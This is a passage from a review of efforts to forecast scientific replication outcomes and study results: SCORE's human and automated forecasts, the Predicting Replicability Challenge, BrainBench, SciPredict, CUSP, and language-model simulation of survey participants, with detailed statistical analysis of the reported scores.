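SCORE, the programme that supplied the replications described earlier, also aimed to forecast their outcomes. According to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*, Adam Russell, then a programme manager at DARPA, wanted something like a credit score for science. Two teams collected forecasts from people and three built automated systems.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) describes how the human teams assessed 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, ran surveys with rewards for accuracy and then prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, used structured discussion. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes that team's data, explains that participants gave their judgements in two rounds and that the team combined them using 38 mathematical methods.

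On 37 high-powered replications, both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%. The Center for Open Science gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but these are for each team's best-performing metric, and choosing the best of many methods after seeing the results inflates accuracy. The sample is also small, so a success rate of 73% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

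The automated systems, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+, were not large language models. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Brown (2026) in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science* that the systems used the leading methods of 2019: knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), a market of trading bots, and programs that analyse the meaning of a paper's sentences. He said language models also did terribly in the first round of the center's public competition, but came close to the human forecasters in the second.

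Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the three systems matched the overall distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Nosek told Zimmer that the machines were "picking up some kind of signal", but with so few replications to test against, a weak signal is hard to distinguish from none. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, correlated human and machine forecasts with replication outcomes and found a median correlation of 0.23, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47.

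### Copying experts and predicting outcomes

Unlike the builders of earlier predictors, the three SCORE teams designed their systems to predict what human experts would say. Altmejd and colleagues, for example, had trained their program on replication outcomes. The SCORE teams' choice was practical because SCORE had human judgements on thousands of claims but replication outcomes for far fewer.

But a machine that imitates imperfect forecasters can lose most of their predictive value. Suppose that experts' scores correlate with outcomes at 0.45, and a machine's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.5. If the machine's scores are related to outcomes only through what they share with the experts' scores, they correlate with outcomes at only 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23. Researchers would need around 150 replications to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

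Experts might mark down the door experiment partly because the journal is obscure and partly because they doubt that photographs of doors affect generosity. A program that is given the journal's name but can't judge the idea would mark the experiment down only for the journal. If the journal's reputation has little to do with replication, the program could agree with experts fairly often and still be unable to predict outcomes. Matching the distribution of expert scores is even easier, since a program could do that while assigning the scores to the wrong claims.

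Imitating expert judgement can work because individual experts are inconsistent, and a program that learns what their judgements have in common can average out some of the noise. Altmejd and colleagues point to about seventy years of research in which simple statistical models predicted outcomes such as reoffending as accurately as professionals did. Models can also agree with experts without being trained on their judgements. Herzenstein and colleagues trained their models only on replication outcomes, but the forecasts still correlated with prediction market prices at about 0.6 when the models had both the text and the controls, and at 0.51 when they had the controls alone. Traders who read the papers were apparently responding to some of the same cues.

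A language model is first trained to imitate human writing, so its agreement with experts is weak evidence that it can predict replications. Testing that ability requires comparing its predictions with actual replication outcomes.

### Markets of people and software

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, combined human and automated forecasts in the same markets. They trained software traders on 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology, and tested them on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were not yet public. The markets ran in April 2023 with 97 researchers and covered five claims from each of six fields.

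Each software trader, which was not a language model, represented one study from the training data, described by 41 features such as its statistics, authors and journal. The trader could only bet that a new claim would have the same replication result as its own study. It bought contracts when the claim's features were close enough to those of its study and the price was favorable. During training, profitable traders stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies of themselves. In the mixed markets, researchers read the papers and traded against this software for 12 hours.

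Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or outperformed the software alone in most fields. They compare mean absolute error, the average distance between the final price and the outcome. The final prices they list also allow other comparisons:

| Forecaster | Claims | Correct | Mean absolute error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 30 | 17 | 0.470 | 0.249 | 0.62 |
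| People and software | 30 | 16 | 0.454 | 0.246 | 0.65 |
| People only | 15 | 9 | 0.443 | 0.244 | 0.66 |
| Always 57%, the actual success rate | 30 | 17 | 0.491 | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| Always 100% | 30 | 17 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.50 |

On this evidence, no market did much better than a constant forecast. The software-only market predicted success for all 30 claims, and 17 of them replicated. Its prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76 and averaged 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed. An AI-assisted open review on PREreview pointed out that beating such a forecaster is weak evidence that adding people helps.

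Mean absolute error is also a poor measure here because it rewards extreme forecasts. Giving every claim a 100% chance of replicating would have produced a lower error than any of the markets, but a very poor Brier score.

The results for people alone cover only economics, sociology and psychology. On the 15 claims in those fields, people got 9 right, the software 8 and the mixed market 7. People did clearly better in psychology, with a mean absolute error of 0.378, compared with 0.523 for the mixed market and 0.528 for the software. This is surprising because most of the software's training data came from psychology.

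In sociology, people appear to have done worst, but this depends on one doubtful number. For a claim that replicated, Chakravorti and colleagues list a human price of 0.23 and a human prediction of success, which can't both be right. If the price was really 0.77, the human error in sociology would fall from 0.536 to about 0.43, close to the mixed market's 0.424.

With five claims per field, one mistake can change the ranking. Human traders pulled the prices of three of the five marketing claims below 50%, while the software alone had given all three more than 60%. One of those three claims failed to replicate, and the other two succeeded.

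## The Predicting Replicability Challenge, 2025 to 2026

The markets of people and software covered only 30 claims, too few to rank the forecasters. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a larger test, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity. Before the outcomes were public, teams used automated methods to forecast whether published claims would replicate. The challenge ran in three rounds from October 2025 to June 2026.

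The center hoped to find a cheap way to tell funders and policymakers which claims most need checking. The challenge also helps show why a forecast succeeded, since a team could not succeed just by finding the published replication.

### What the teams received

For each claim, the Center for Open Science gave teams a short passage stating the result, details of the article, and the effect size and p-value when available. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The article reported only p < .05, but the teams received an exact, recomputed value of .006. The exact value is useful because p < .05 could also mean .049, which is much weaker evidence. For another claim, that rising unemployment goes with more negative framing of the European Union, the teams received p < .001 and no effect size.

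Teams could also read the full papers through their own institutions or with help from the Center for Open Science. To develop their methods, they started with 300 outcomes selected from FORRT's database of replications. The center planned to add more during the year.

Each team gave every claim a score between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the claim would replicate. Teams could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and the center ranked each team by its best set. This inflates the results slightly, because which set scores best depends partly on luck. In round 1, all ten teams submitted three sets.

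### Whether anyone could look up the answers

The outcomes for the first two rounds came from SCORE, and in November 2025 the center stated that they were not yet public. The main article on them, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, appeared online on 1 April 2026, almost three months after the second deadline of 7 January. It cites a 2025 preprint by Abatayo and colleagues from the same programme, so some summary figures may have been public earlier, but teams could not have learned from them which claims replicated.

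Round 3 used outcomes from the Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project*, which repeats studies of health behaviour published between 2015 and 2024. The center asked the researchers running these replications to keep their results private until December 2026, six months after the round's deadline. Some results probably did not exist when teams made their forecasts. Only 41 of the 46 claims that teams scored had completed replications when the center reported the round's results in August.

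Many people knew SCORE's outcomes before they were public. *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022) reported that hundreds of researchers had worked on its replications and related checks, and that the project was already preparing its data for release. Chakravorti and colleagues used 119 SCORE outcomes to train and test their software traders, whose markets ran in 2023. If the 262 claims in rounds 1 and 2 all came from the 274 in the SCORE article, and each of the 119 outcomes was for a separate claim among those 274, then at least 107 of the 119 claims were also in the competition. There is no sign that anyone exploited this, but the outcomes were less secret than those of a replication that nobody has run yet.

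The replication plans are another possible source of information. SCORE's researchers registered their designs on the Open Science Framework, the Center for Open Science's online repository, before they ran the studies. The center's *SCORE* pages now link to a searchable registry with hundreds of these registrations, though it is unclear whether teams could see them before the deadlines.

A plan can help someone predict the result, since a larger replication is more likely to detect a small effect. SCORE's researchers tested 146 of their 274 claims on existing data, such as surveys that others had collected. If a plan named such a dataset and anyone could download it, an AI agent could run the replication itself and submit the outcome as a forecast. This is only a possibility, but keeping the outcomes private would not prevent it.

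### Results of the three rounds

The Center for Open Science reported the results below. The comparisons between teams and between the top and bottom claims use each team's best set of scores. The median AUC and median accuracy come from the Center's preprint on the first two rounds. AUC measures how well the scores rank claims that replicated above claims that failed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
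|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims evaluated | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | – |
| Replication rate, top fifth of scores | About 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of scores | – | 33% | 29% |

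In round 1, every team did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which would score about 0.33 on average, but worse than predicting 0.5 for every claim. The claims that teams rated likely to replicate did so about as often as the claims they rated unlikely to.

All 15 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 in round 2, but this is weak evidence of skill. When 55% of claims replicate, giving every claim the same score between 0.50 and 0.60 also beats 0.25. A team that gave every claim the 52% replication rate from round 1 would have scored 0.248. The rise in AUC is better evidence of progress, because a constant forecast always has an AUC of 0.5. The median AUC of 0.66 is still below the 0.76 that both human teams reached in SCORE, though people were tested on a different and smaller set of claims. The center reports that the top models in round 2 matched or beat earlier efforts to predict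 these claims, depending on the comparison.

### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping claims that received the same forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and the share of the group that replicated. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall replication rate, so it is large when the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that fail. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the overall replication rate multiplied by one minus that rate, and forecasters can't change it.

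Take 100 claims, of which 55 replicate. Uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. A forecaster puts them into three groups:

| Claims | Forecast | Number that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 33 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 6 |

Each forecast matches its group's replication rate, so the calibration error is zero. The middle group adds nothing to resolution because it replicates at the overall rate. The other 40 claims are in groups whose rates differ from the overall rate by 0.25, so resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.025. The Brier score is 0 − 0.025 + 0.2475 = 0.2225.

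If the forecaster adds 0.15 to every forecast, the ranking stays the same, but the calibration error becomes 0.15² = 0.0225. The Brier score rises to 0.245, which cancels nearly all the benefit of distinguishing claims that replicate from those that don't.

After round 2, the Center for Open Science wrote that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. That target is demanding because, with a 55% replication rate, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would need resolution of 0.0475. A forecaster could achieve this by splitting the claims into two halves that replicate 77% and 33% of the time. The round 2 teams achieved almost exactly this separation, but only between the fifths of claims they rated most and least likely to replicate. The claims in between replicated at about the overall rate.

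The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the center's criticisms, that the scores for claims that failed in round 2 were too high. Those scores centred around 0.5, while scores for claims that replicated centred closer to 0.6. The rates in the top and bottom fifths imply resolution of about 0.02, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with that resolution would give an average of about 0.51 to claims that fail and 0.59 to claims that replicate. The high scores for failed claims therefore mostly reflect the teams' limited ability to tell which claims would replicate, and are not evidence that the models overestimated how often published claims replicate.

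The scores showed signs of overconfidence at both extremes. Claims with scores below 0.3 replicated more often than their scores implied, and claims with scores above 0.9 replicated less often.

### Why forecasts improved after round 1

The most obvious explanation for the improvement is that the center gave teams the 132 outcomes from round 1 to train on before round 2. Those outcomes came from the same programme as the round 2 claims, whereas FORRT's replications came from many projects that chose and tested claims in different ways.

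New entrants can't fully explain the improvement. Seven of the 15 teams in round 2 were new, but the eight returning teams also beat 0.25, which none of them had done in round 1.

The new training data could also have helped if some papers appeared in both rounds. Some of SCORE's papers supplied several claims, and if the center divided the claims at random, a paper with two claims had roughly an even chance of appearing in both. The outcome of its round 1 claim would then have been a strong hint about the outcome of its round 2 claim, particularly if the same replication team tested both on the same data. A program could use this hint without learning anything general about which research replicates.

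Round 3 provides a partial check, because its claims came from a different project and could not have benefited in this way. The top fifth still replicated 32 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. But each fifth of the 41 claims contains only about eight, so the gap for a single team has a standard error of about 24 points. Averaging over 15 teams makes the estimate more precise, though not by much if the teams favoured the same claims.

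The claims in round 2 may have been easier to tell apart. The center thinks a difference in difficulty is unlikely because the uncertainty term barely changed (0.249 in round 1 and 0.247 in round 2), but that term depends only on the overall replication rate. Even if 55% of claims replicate in each of two sets, forecasters will find it easier to separate the claims in a set where half the p-values are near .0001 and half are near .04 than in a set where every p-value is near .02.

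Some evidence suggests such a difference. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) presents a simple model that estimates the chance of replication from the original study's test statistics alone. Across earlier replications in economics, psychology and social science, the model had a Brier score of 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 of prediction markets. Teams in round 1 had p-values for many claims and hundreds of past outcomes to learn from, yet none beat 0.25. Either their methods were poor or p-values were less informative for those claims than for earlier ones. SCORE has since released its data, so researchers can test this by predicting the outcomes in both rounds from the p-value alone and scoring those predictions.

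### Why calibration weakened in round 3

In round 3, the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than their scores implied. The center suggests that teams had anchored on the replication rates of the first two rounds, 52% and 55%, whereas only 46% of the health claims in round 3 replicated. If a team's forecasts averaged 0.55, the 0.09 gap between that average and the actual rate would alone add at least 0.09², or about 0.008, to its calibration error.

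Resolution also fell, and by more than the center's phrase "modest drop" suggests. The gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank from 45 points to 32. Resolution depends on squared differences, so a gap about 30% smaller roughly halves it, from about 0.020 to 0.010. With uncertainty of 0.249, a typical team would then score 0.249 − 0.010 + 0.008 = 0.247, before any other calibration error. This rough estimate fits the round's results, in which about half of the teams beat 0.25.

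Teams could not easily have avoided the anchoring error, because the replication rates of earlier rounds were a sensible starting point. The 9-point drop to 46% may not reflect a real difference between the fields. With 41 claims, the replication rate has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could fairly easily produce a drop of that size.

Lower statistical power could also have reduced the replication rate for the health claims. The health project asks researchers to aim for 90% power to detect the original effect, while the median power in SCORE was 99.6%. If a claim's true effect is half the published size, a replication with 99.6% power would succeed about 64% of the time, and one with 90% power only about 37% of the time. A model trained on SCORE would therefore overestimate the replication rate for the health claims, even if it assessed the original research perfectly. The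 actual difference in power may be smaller, because health replications could use large existing surveys and some probably exceeded the 90% target.

The small number of claims also makes the count of 8 successful teams hard to interpret. A forecaster who flipped a coin to give each claim either 0.4 or 0.6 would beat 0.25 if more than 55% of the scores fell on the correct side of 0.5. If half of the claims replicate, that would happen about 27% of the time with 41 claims and 13% of the time with 130. Submitting three different sets of scores would raise both chances.

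### Language models in the challenge

The rules allowed language models, agents built on them and any other automated method. Brian Nosek said that language models did terribly in round 1 and came close to human forecasters in round 2, which suggests that some teams used them. But the center announced the three sets of results without naming any teams or describing their methods. A team could have entered a random forest trained on p-values and effect sizes, much like the one Altmejd and colleagues built in 2019, and done fairly well.

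The improvement in round 2 therefore can't be credited to language models without more information about the entries. The rules require teams to publish detailed descriptions of their methods when the challenge ends. In August 2026 the center also promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's automated forecasts.

If some of the successful teams did use language models, the models probably did not recall the outcomes they were scored on. This is the main strength of the design, and it largely rules out the first of the four routes to a correct forecast. Some recall is still possible because SCORE's claims date from 2009 to 2018, and other researchers may have published their own replications since then. A model trained on a report of an independent failed replication could give the claim a low score without any information about SCORE's own test.

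A model could still use the other three routes. Teams knew which article each claim came from and could read it, so a model could rate a priming study as less likely to replicate because of the field's or an author's reputation. Teams also received the p-values and effect sizes, which a model could use as cues. And a model could judge from the claim itself whether conflict between people's goals is likely to make them feel short of time.

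## Choosing the real abstract over an altered one: BrainBench

Teams in the Predicting Replicability Challenge had to forecast what would happen when somebody repeated a study. In BrainBench, language models and neuroscientists instead saw two versions of an abstract, one with the published result and one with an altered result, and had to pick the published one. The models clearly beat the neuroscientists in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024).

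### How an item works

The abstracts came from 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team altered 200 of them, and GPT-4 altered another 100. Each alteration substantially changed the result but kept the background and methods. An editor might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases", then fix any later sentence that revealed the change. Editors were also warned against writing results that might be true alongside the original. For example, replacing "hippocampus" with "striatum" in an imaging study of learning might produce a true statement, because both regions may have been active.

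The models did not have to answer a question. The researchers instead measured each version's perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment, given all the text before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Suppose an invented abstract contains the words "Silencing the hippocampus impaired memory for mazes", and the altered version has "improved" instead of "impaired". A model might give the last four words these probabilities:

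| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| "impaired" or "improved" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "memory" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "for" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "mazes" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four multiplied | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Perplexity | 2.66 | 3.98 |

The original has the lower perplexity, so the model gets the item right. In a 250-word abstract, the same fivefold difference on one word would raise the perplexity from 10 to about 10.06, which is enough because the choice depends only on which version has the lower perplexity. In real items, the altered word also affects the probabilities of later words, so the gap would be wider if the conclusion fit "impaired" better than "improved".

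### What models and experts scored

The 15 models in the main comparison averaged 81.4% on the 200 expert-written items, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists, who averaged ten years of experience, scored 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the item raised their score to 66.2%. A single model's score on 200 items has a standard error of just under 3 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is too large to be luck.

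These models date from 2022 and 2023, and some had only 7 billion parameters. Versions trained further for conversation scored about 2 to 4 points lower than the originals. Luo and colleagues later tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model from April 2024, which scored 82.5%.

The team also made BrainGPT by training the general model Mistral-7B further on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. Lane, in *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, gives its score as 86%, up from 83%, a gain of about six items. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after training. Training on neuroscience papers should lower that perplexity even if it doesn't help a model choose between results.

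| Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), trained only on neuroscience | 63% |
| Neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists, top fifth of expertise | 66.2% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 (774 million), trained only on neuroscience | 72% |
| Average of 15 general models | 81.4% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 82.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% |
| BrainGPT | 86% |

Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the size of the difference between the two abstracts' perplexities. They sorted the items into 20 groups by confidence and found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model. They call this calibration, but a difference in perplexity is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the sense used for the replication forecasts. The difference does help someone decide which of a model's choices to trust.

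Models and experts also tended to find different items hard. Item difficulty had an average correlation of 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. The low correlation with experts is probably partly due to noise, since only about five experts judged each item. Even so, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that the difference was useful. The study combined human answers with those of three Llama 2 models on the items that GPT-4 had written, weighting each answer by confidence. Adding a person improved every combination of models, even though people were less accurate than the models. Without the confidence weighting, adding a person did not reliably help.

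To find out whether models used the whole abstract, Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences containing altered results. Accuracy fell sharply. The drop was smaller when the models also saw unrelated sentences from the same subfield, so general neuroscience text helps a little, but the study's own background and methods help more. This is good evidence that the models connect a result with the experiment that produced it. But authors write the background after they know the result, and they tend to introduce the ideas that their findings support. The models could therefore be inferring some results from hints in the background rather than predicting them from the methods.

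### Whether the models had seen the abstracts

A model that had memorized the original abstracts would assign them low perplexity and get the items right without predicting anything. Luo and colleagues checked for this by dividing each text's size after compression with zlib, a file-compression program, by its perplexity. Zlib isn't trained on any text, so if a passage compresses poorly but has low perplexity, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears on many web pages, had the high ratio expected of a memorized text, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

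This check can detect a text that a model has seen many times, but probably not one it has seen once. For some models, the team knew which scientific articles were in the training data, and those articles had about the same ratios as articles that were not. The team suggests that models store rarely repeated articles as general patterns. That may be true, but a normal ratio still can't show that an abstract was absent from the training data.

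The dates are more reassuring about whether the models had seen the abstracts in training. The training data for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ended between July and December 2022, before the journal published any of them. Some of the papers could have appeared online earlier as preprints. If the models had trained on those, they should have done better on papers from early 2023 than on papers from late 2023, but Luo and colleagues found no relationship between publication date and difficulty for the three large models they checked.

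The strongest evidence against memorization comes from models the researchers trained themselves. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small 2019 design, only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. The smallest version matched the experts at 63%, and a version six times larger reached 72%. The training data excluded preprints and the test items, so these scores can't come from remembered abstracts. The results don't rule out some contamination in the larger, more broadly trained models, which scored about 10 points higher, but their size and training are enough to explain the difference.

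### Reading the literature backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) examined what a tiny model that can match neuroscientists has learned. They trained GPT-2 on the neuroscience papers with their characters in reverse order, so that "memory" became "yromem" and each paper began with its last letter. The backward models were slightly more accurate on reversed BrainBench items than the forward models were on normal ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that language models are "general pattern learning machines" and that their success does not show that they process language as people do.

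Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, pointed out two errors in the earlier study. It had divided forward and backward text into different word fragments and had left out a marker at the start of each text, so the forward and backward perplexities were not comparable. They trained new models without these errors and again found similar accuracy in both directions, this time with no hint of a backward advantage.

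They also proved that a perfect model would give a text the same perplexity whatever order it processed the text in. The probability that "hippocampus" and "memory" appear together is the probability of "hippocampus" times the probability of "memory" given "hippocampus", and starting from "memory" gives the same answer. A model can therefore do well on BrainBench by learning which methods, brain regions and results occur together, without following an argument from premise to conclusion.

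This is pattern matching in a broad sense, but the patterns need not be shallow. The models might have learned that papers on a certain receptor usually report "increases", or that silencing a brain region impairs whatever the region normally does, which is a real fact about brains. Reversing the text preserves both patterns, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the models learned.

### The published result as the right answer

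A BrainBench answer is correct if it matches what the journal printed. Nobody repeated the experiments to check the results, so an item would have the same answer even if its finding were false. The scoring method also targets published text, because each version followed the words "Here is an abstract from a neuroscience publication", and perplexity measured how well the text fit that description. BrainBench therefore tests the ability to complete a paper, which an earlier section distinguished from estimating what a new experiment would find.

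Suppose a small study reports that a drug improves memory in mice, but the drug does nothing. The altered abstract reports that it impairs memory. A model that takes the literature at face value picks "improves" and gets the item right. A forecaster who knows the truth has to guess, because both versions report an effect. If 30 of 100 items were like this and the other 70 reported accurate results, someone who knew only the truth would score 85% on average, while someone who knew only what journals publish could score 100%. So a model that had fully absorbed publication bias could do very well on BrainBench, and could even beat a model that had learned to discount published findings.

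The small GPT-2 models come close to being real examples. They learned only from journal articles, which include some critical reviews but not the blog posts and news stories about failed replications, and the largest of these models beat the experts.

The best reply is that in many items the two versions differ in the direction of an effect or the brain region involved, not in whether an effect exists, so both report a positive result. The instructions for GPT-4 even listed altering a non-significant finding as a common mistake. A model that had learned only that journals prefer significant results would therefore get about half of these items right, far below 81.4%. The published direction is also usually correct when an effect exists. About 86% of SCORE's significant replications found an effect in the original direction, although those studies were in social science.

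This reply shows that the models must have learned a lot about neuroscience, or at least its literature. But BrainBench is a poor test of discounting, because the choice is never between an effect and no effect. Journals may also select results by their direction. If authors and reviewers distrust results that contradict an accepted theory, the theory will predict published directions better than true ones.

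A model's mistakes are ambiguous for the same reason. The average model missed about 37 of the 200 items, and the study may have been wrong on some of those. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiments where models most confidently preferred the altered result.

### Harder questions in other sciences

Later tests in other fields give models less help than BrainBench does. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others required a number or a description of the result. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Models generally did worst when they had to give a number, so BrainBench's high scores probably come partly from offering only two options.

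The models' confidence was also much less useful on SciPredict than on BrainBench. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. SciPredict used the models' own ratings, whereas BrainBench used differences in perplexity. Luo and colleagues had warned that asking a model for a judgment may be less reliable than measuring its probabilities.

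SciPredict still treats the published result as the right answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models can judge what is true. It gives models a series of published results in biology, such as findings from gene-editing screens, and asks for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Without extra training, even leading models were systematically underconfident and had Brier scores about the same as a forecaster who always gives the overall share of true hypotheses. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities improved both calibration and discrimination. Much of the weakness was therefore in how the models turned evidence into probabilities.

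### Whether and when advances happen: CUSP

BrainBench items describe experiments that researchers have already run, so they don't test whether a model can predict which findings will appear at all. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test with 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly papers in leading journals and prominent AI research. The questions cover whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it, how to design a solution and when the advance would appear.

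The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time for events after its training cutoff. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time. None of the six models scored above 52.6% on that question, and always answering "No" would have scored 57%. The models also predicted dates that were too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and more than two years for the older GPT-4o.

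One event was a report in December 2025 that certain compounds made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 was asked whether this would happen and wrongly answered "No" because the claim was so specific. It also wrongly answered "Yes" to an altered claim in which the compounds did not improve pain relief.

The contrast with BrainBench comes partly from the question format. Suppose a model gives a real claim a 30% chance of being true and its altered version 20%. It would choose the real claim over the altered one, but if asked about each separately, it would answer "No" both times and be right only once. A model can therefore pick the more plausible of two results and still be bad at predicting whether that result will happen.

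The yes-or-no questions may also measure something other than foresight. GPT-5.4 could have read about events from before its training cutoff, but it did no better on them, scoring about 50%. The right answer to an altered claim is "No" because the source paper reported something else, whether or not anyone has shown the claim to be false. Like BrainBench, CUSP compares models' answers with the published record.

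Human participants, however, correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions about 100 AI-related events, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. That is a substantial gap, but GPT-4o was an old model by then, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any event they recognized, but they may still have known more about recent developments than they realized.

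The late dates are harder to interpret because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose that five of ten advances arrive in early 2026 and the other five in early 2028. A forecaster who says 2027 for all ten is right on average, but a test built in March 2026 would include only the first five, so every forecast would look late. Wu and colleagues also asked about events that had not happened yet, which avoids this selection problem, much like publication bias. In one such question, every model predicted that AI agents would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, later than they did. An agent reached that score in May 2026, a month after the starting point given in the question.

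## Estimating results by simulating the participants

Researchers also forecast an experiment's result by having a language model answer the experiment's questions many times in the role of its participants, then calculating the result from those answers as they would from real ones. Unlike in BrainBench and CUSP, they do not mention papers or results to the model. They call the model's answers simulated participants, or sometimes silicon samples.

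A simulation of the door experiment might start with a demographic profile, such as that of a 34-year-old woman in Ohio who finished high school and is politically moderate. The prompt then describes the stimulus ("You have just sorted photographs of locked doors") and ends with the outcome question ("You have $10. How much do you give to a stranger?"). The model replies with a number. The researcher does this for 1,000 profiles chosen to resemble the population, then repeats the process with open doors. If the average gift is $4.10 after locked doors and $4.30 after open ones, the predicted effect is 20 cents.

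The prompt doesn't include a p-value, a sample size or an author's name, so the model can't use them as cues. It could still reproduce a memorized result, but only by recognizing the experiment from its materials and answering as the participants in the published study did.

Simulations can also put the same person in both conditions as if each were the first, which real experiments can't do. This removes the chance differences between groups that make small experiments noisy. But a simulated participant usually gets a description of the stimulus, not the stimulus itself. Real students might hardly notice that the doors were locked, whereas the prompt states it right before the question about money. The method therefore suits surveys, where the treatment is already text.

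Statistical significance is hard to interpret when a language model simulates the participants, because the researcher can collect as many answers as the budget allows. With 1,000 answers per condition, a difference of about 0.09 SD is significant, and with 100,000 per condition, a difference of about 0.009 SD is. The extra answers give a more precise estimate of how the model responds, but they add no information about people.

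The other is the standardized effect size. If real people's gifts have an SD of $2.50, a 20-cent difference is 0.08 SD. But if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, with an SD of 25 cents, the same difference is 0.8 SD.

### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of this method in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July. They built an archive of 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to simulate the participants.

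The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. In a 2024 draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* article, notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The people and the model must therefore have made partly different mistakes, as they did on BrainBench.

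GPT-4 could have read some of these results during training, so the team separately checked the studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, and the correlation remained high. In the 2024 draft it was 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.74 for published ones. If GPT-4 were mostly repeating results from its training data, one would expect a higher correlation for the published studies.

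That is good evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unpublished studies better. The unpublished studies may have had more varied true effects, which would raise the correlation even if the prediction errors were the same size. For example, if predictions have a random error with an SD of 3 percentage points, the correlation is about 0.86 when the true effects have an SD of 5 points, but only 0.45 when they have an SD of 1.5 points.

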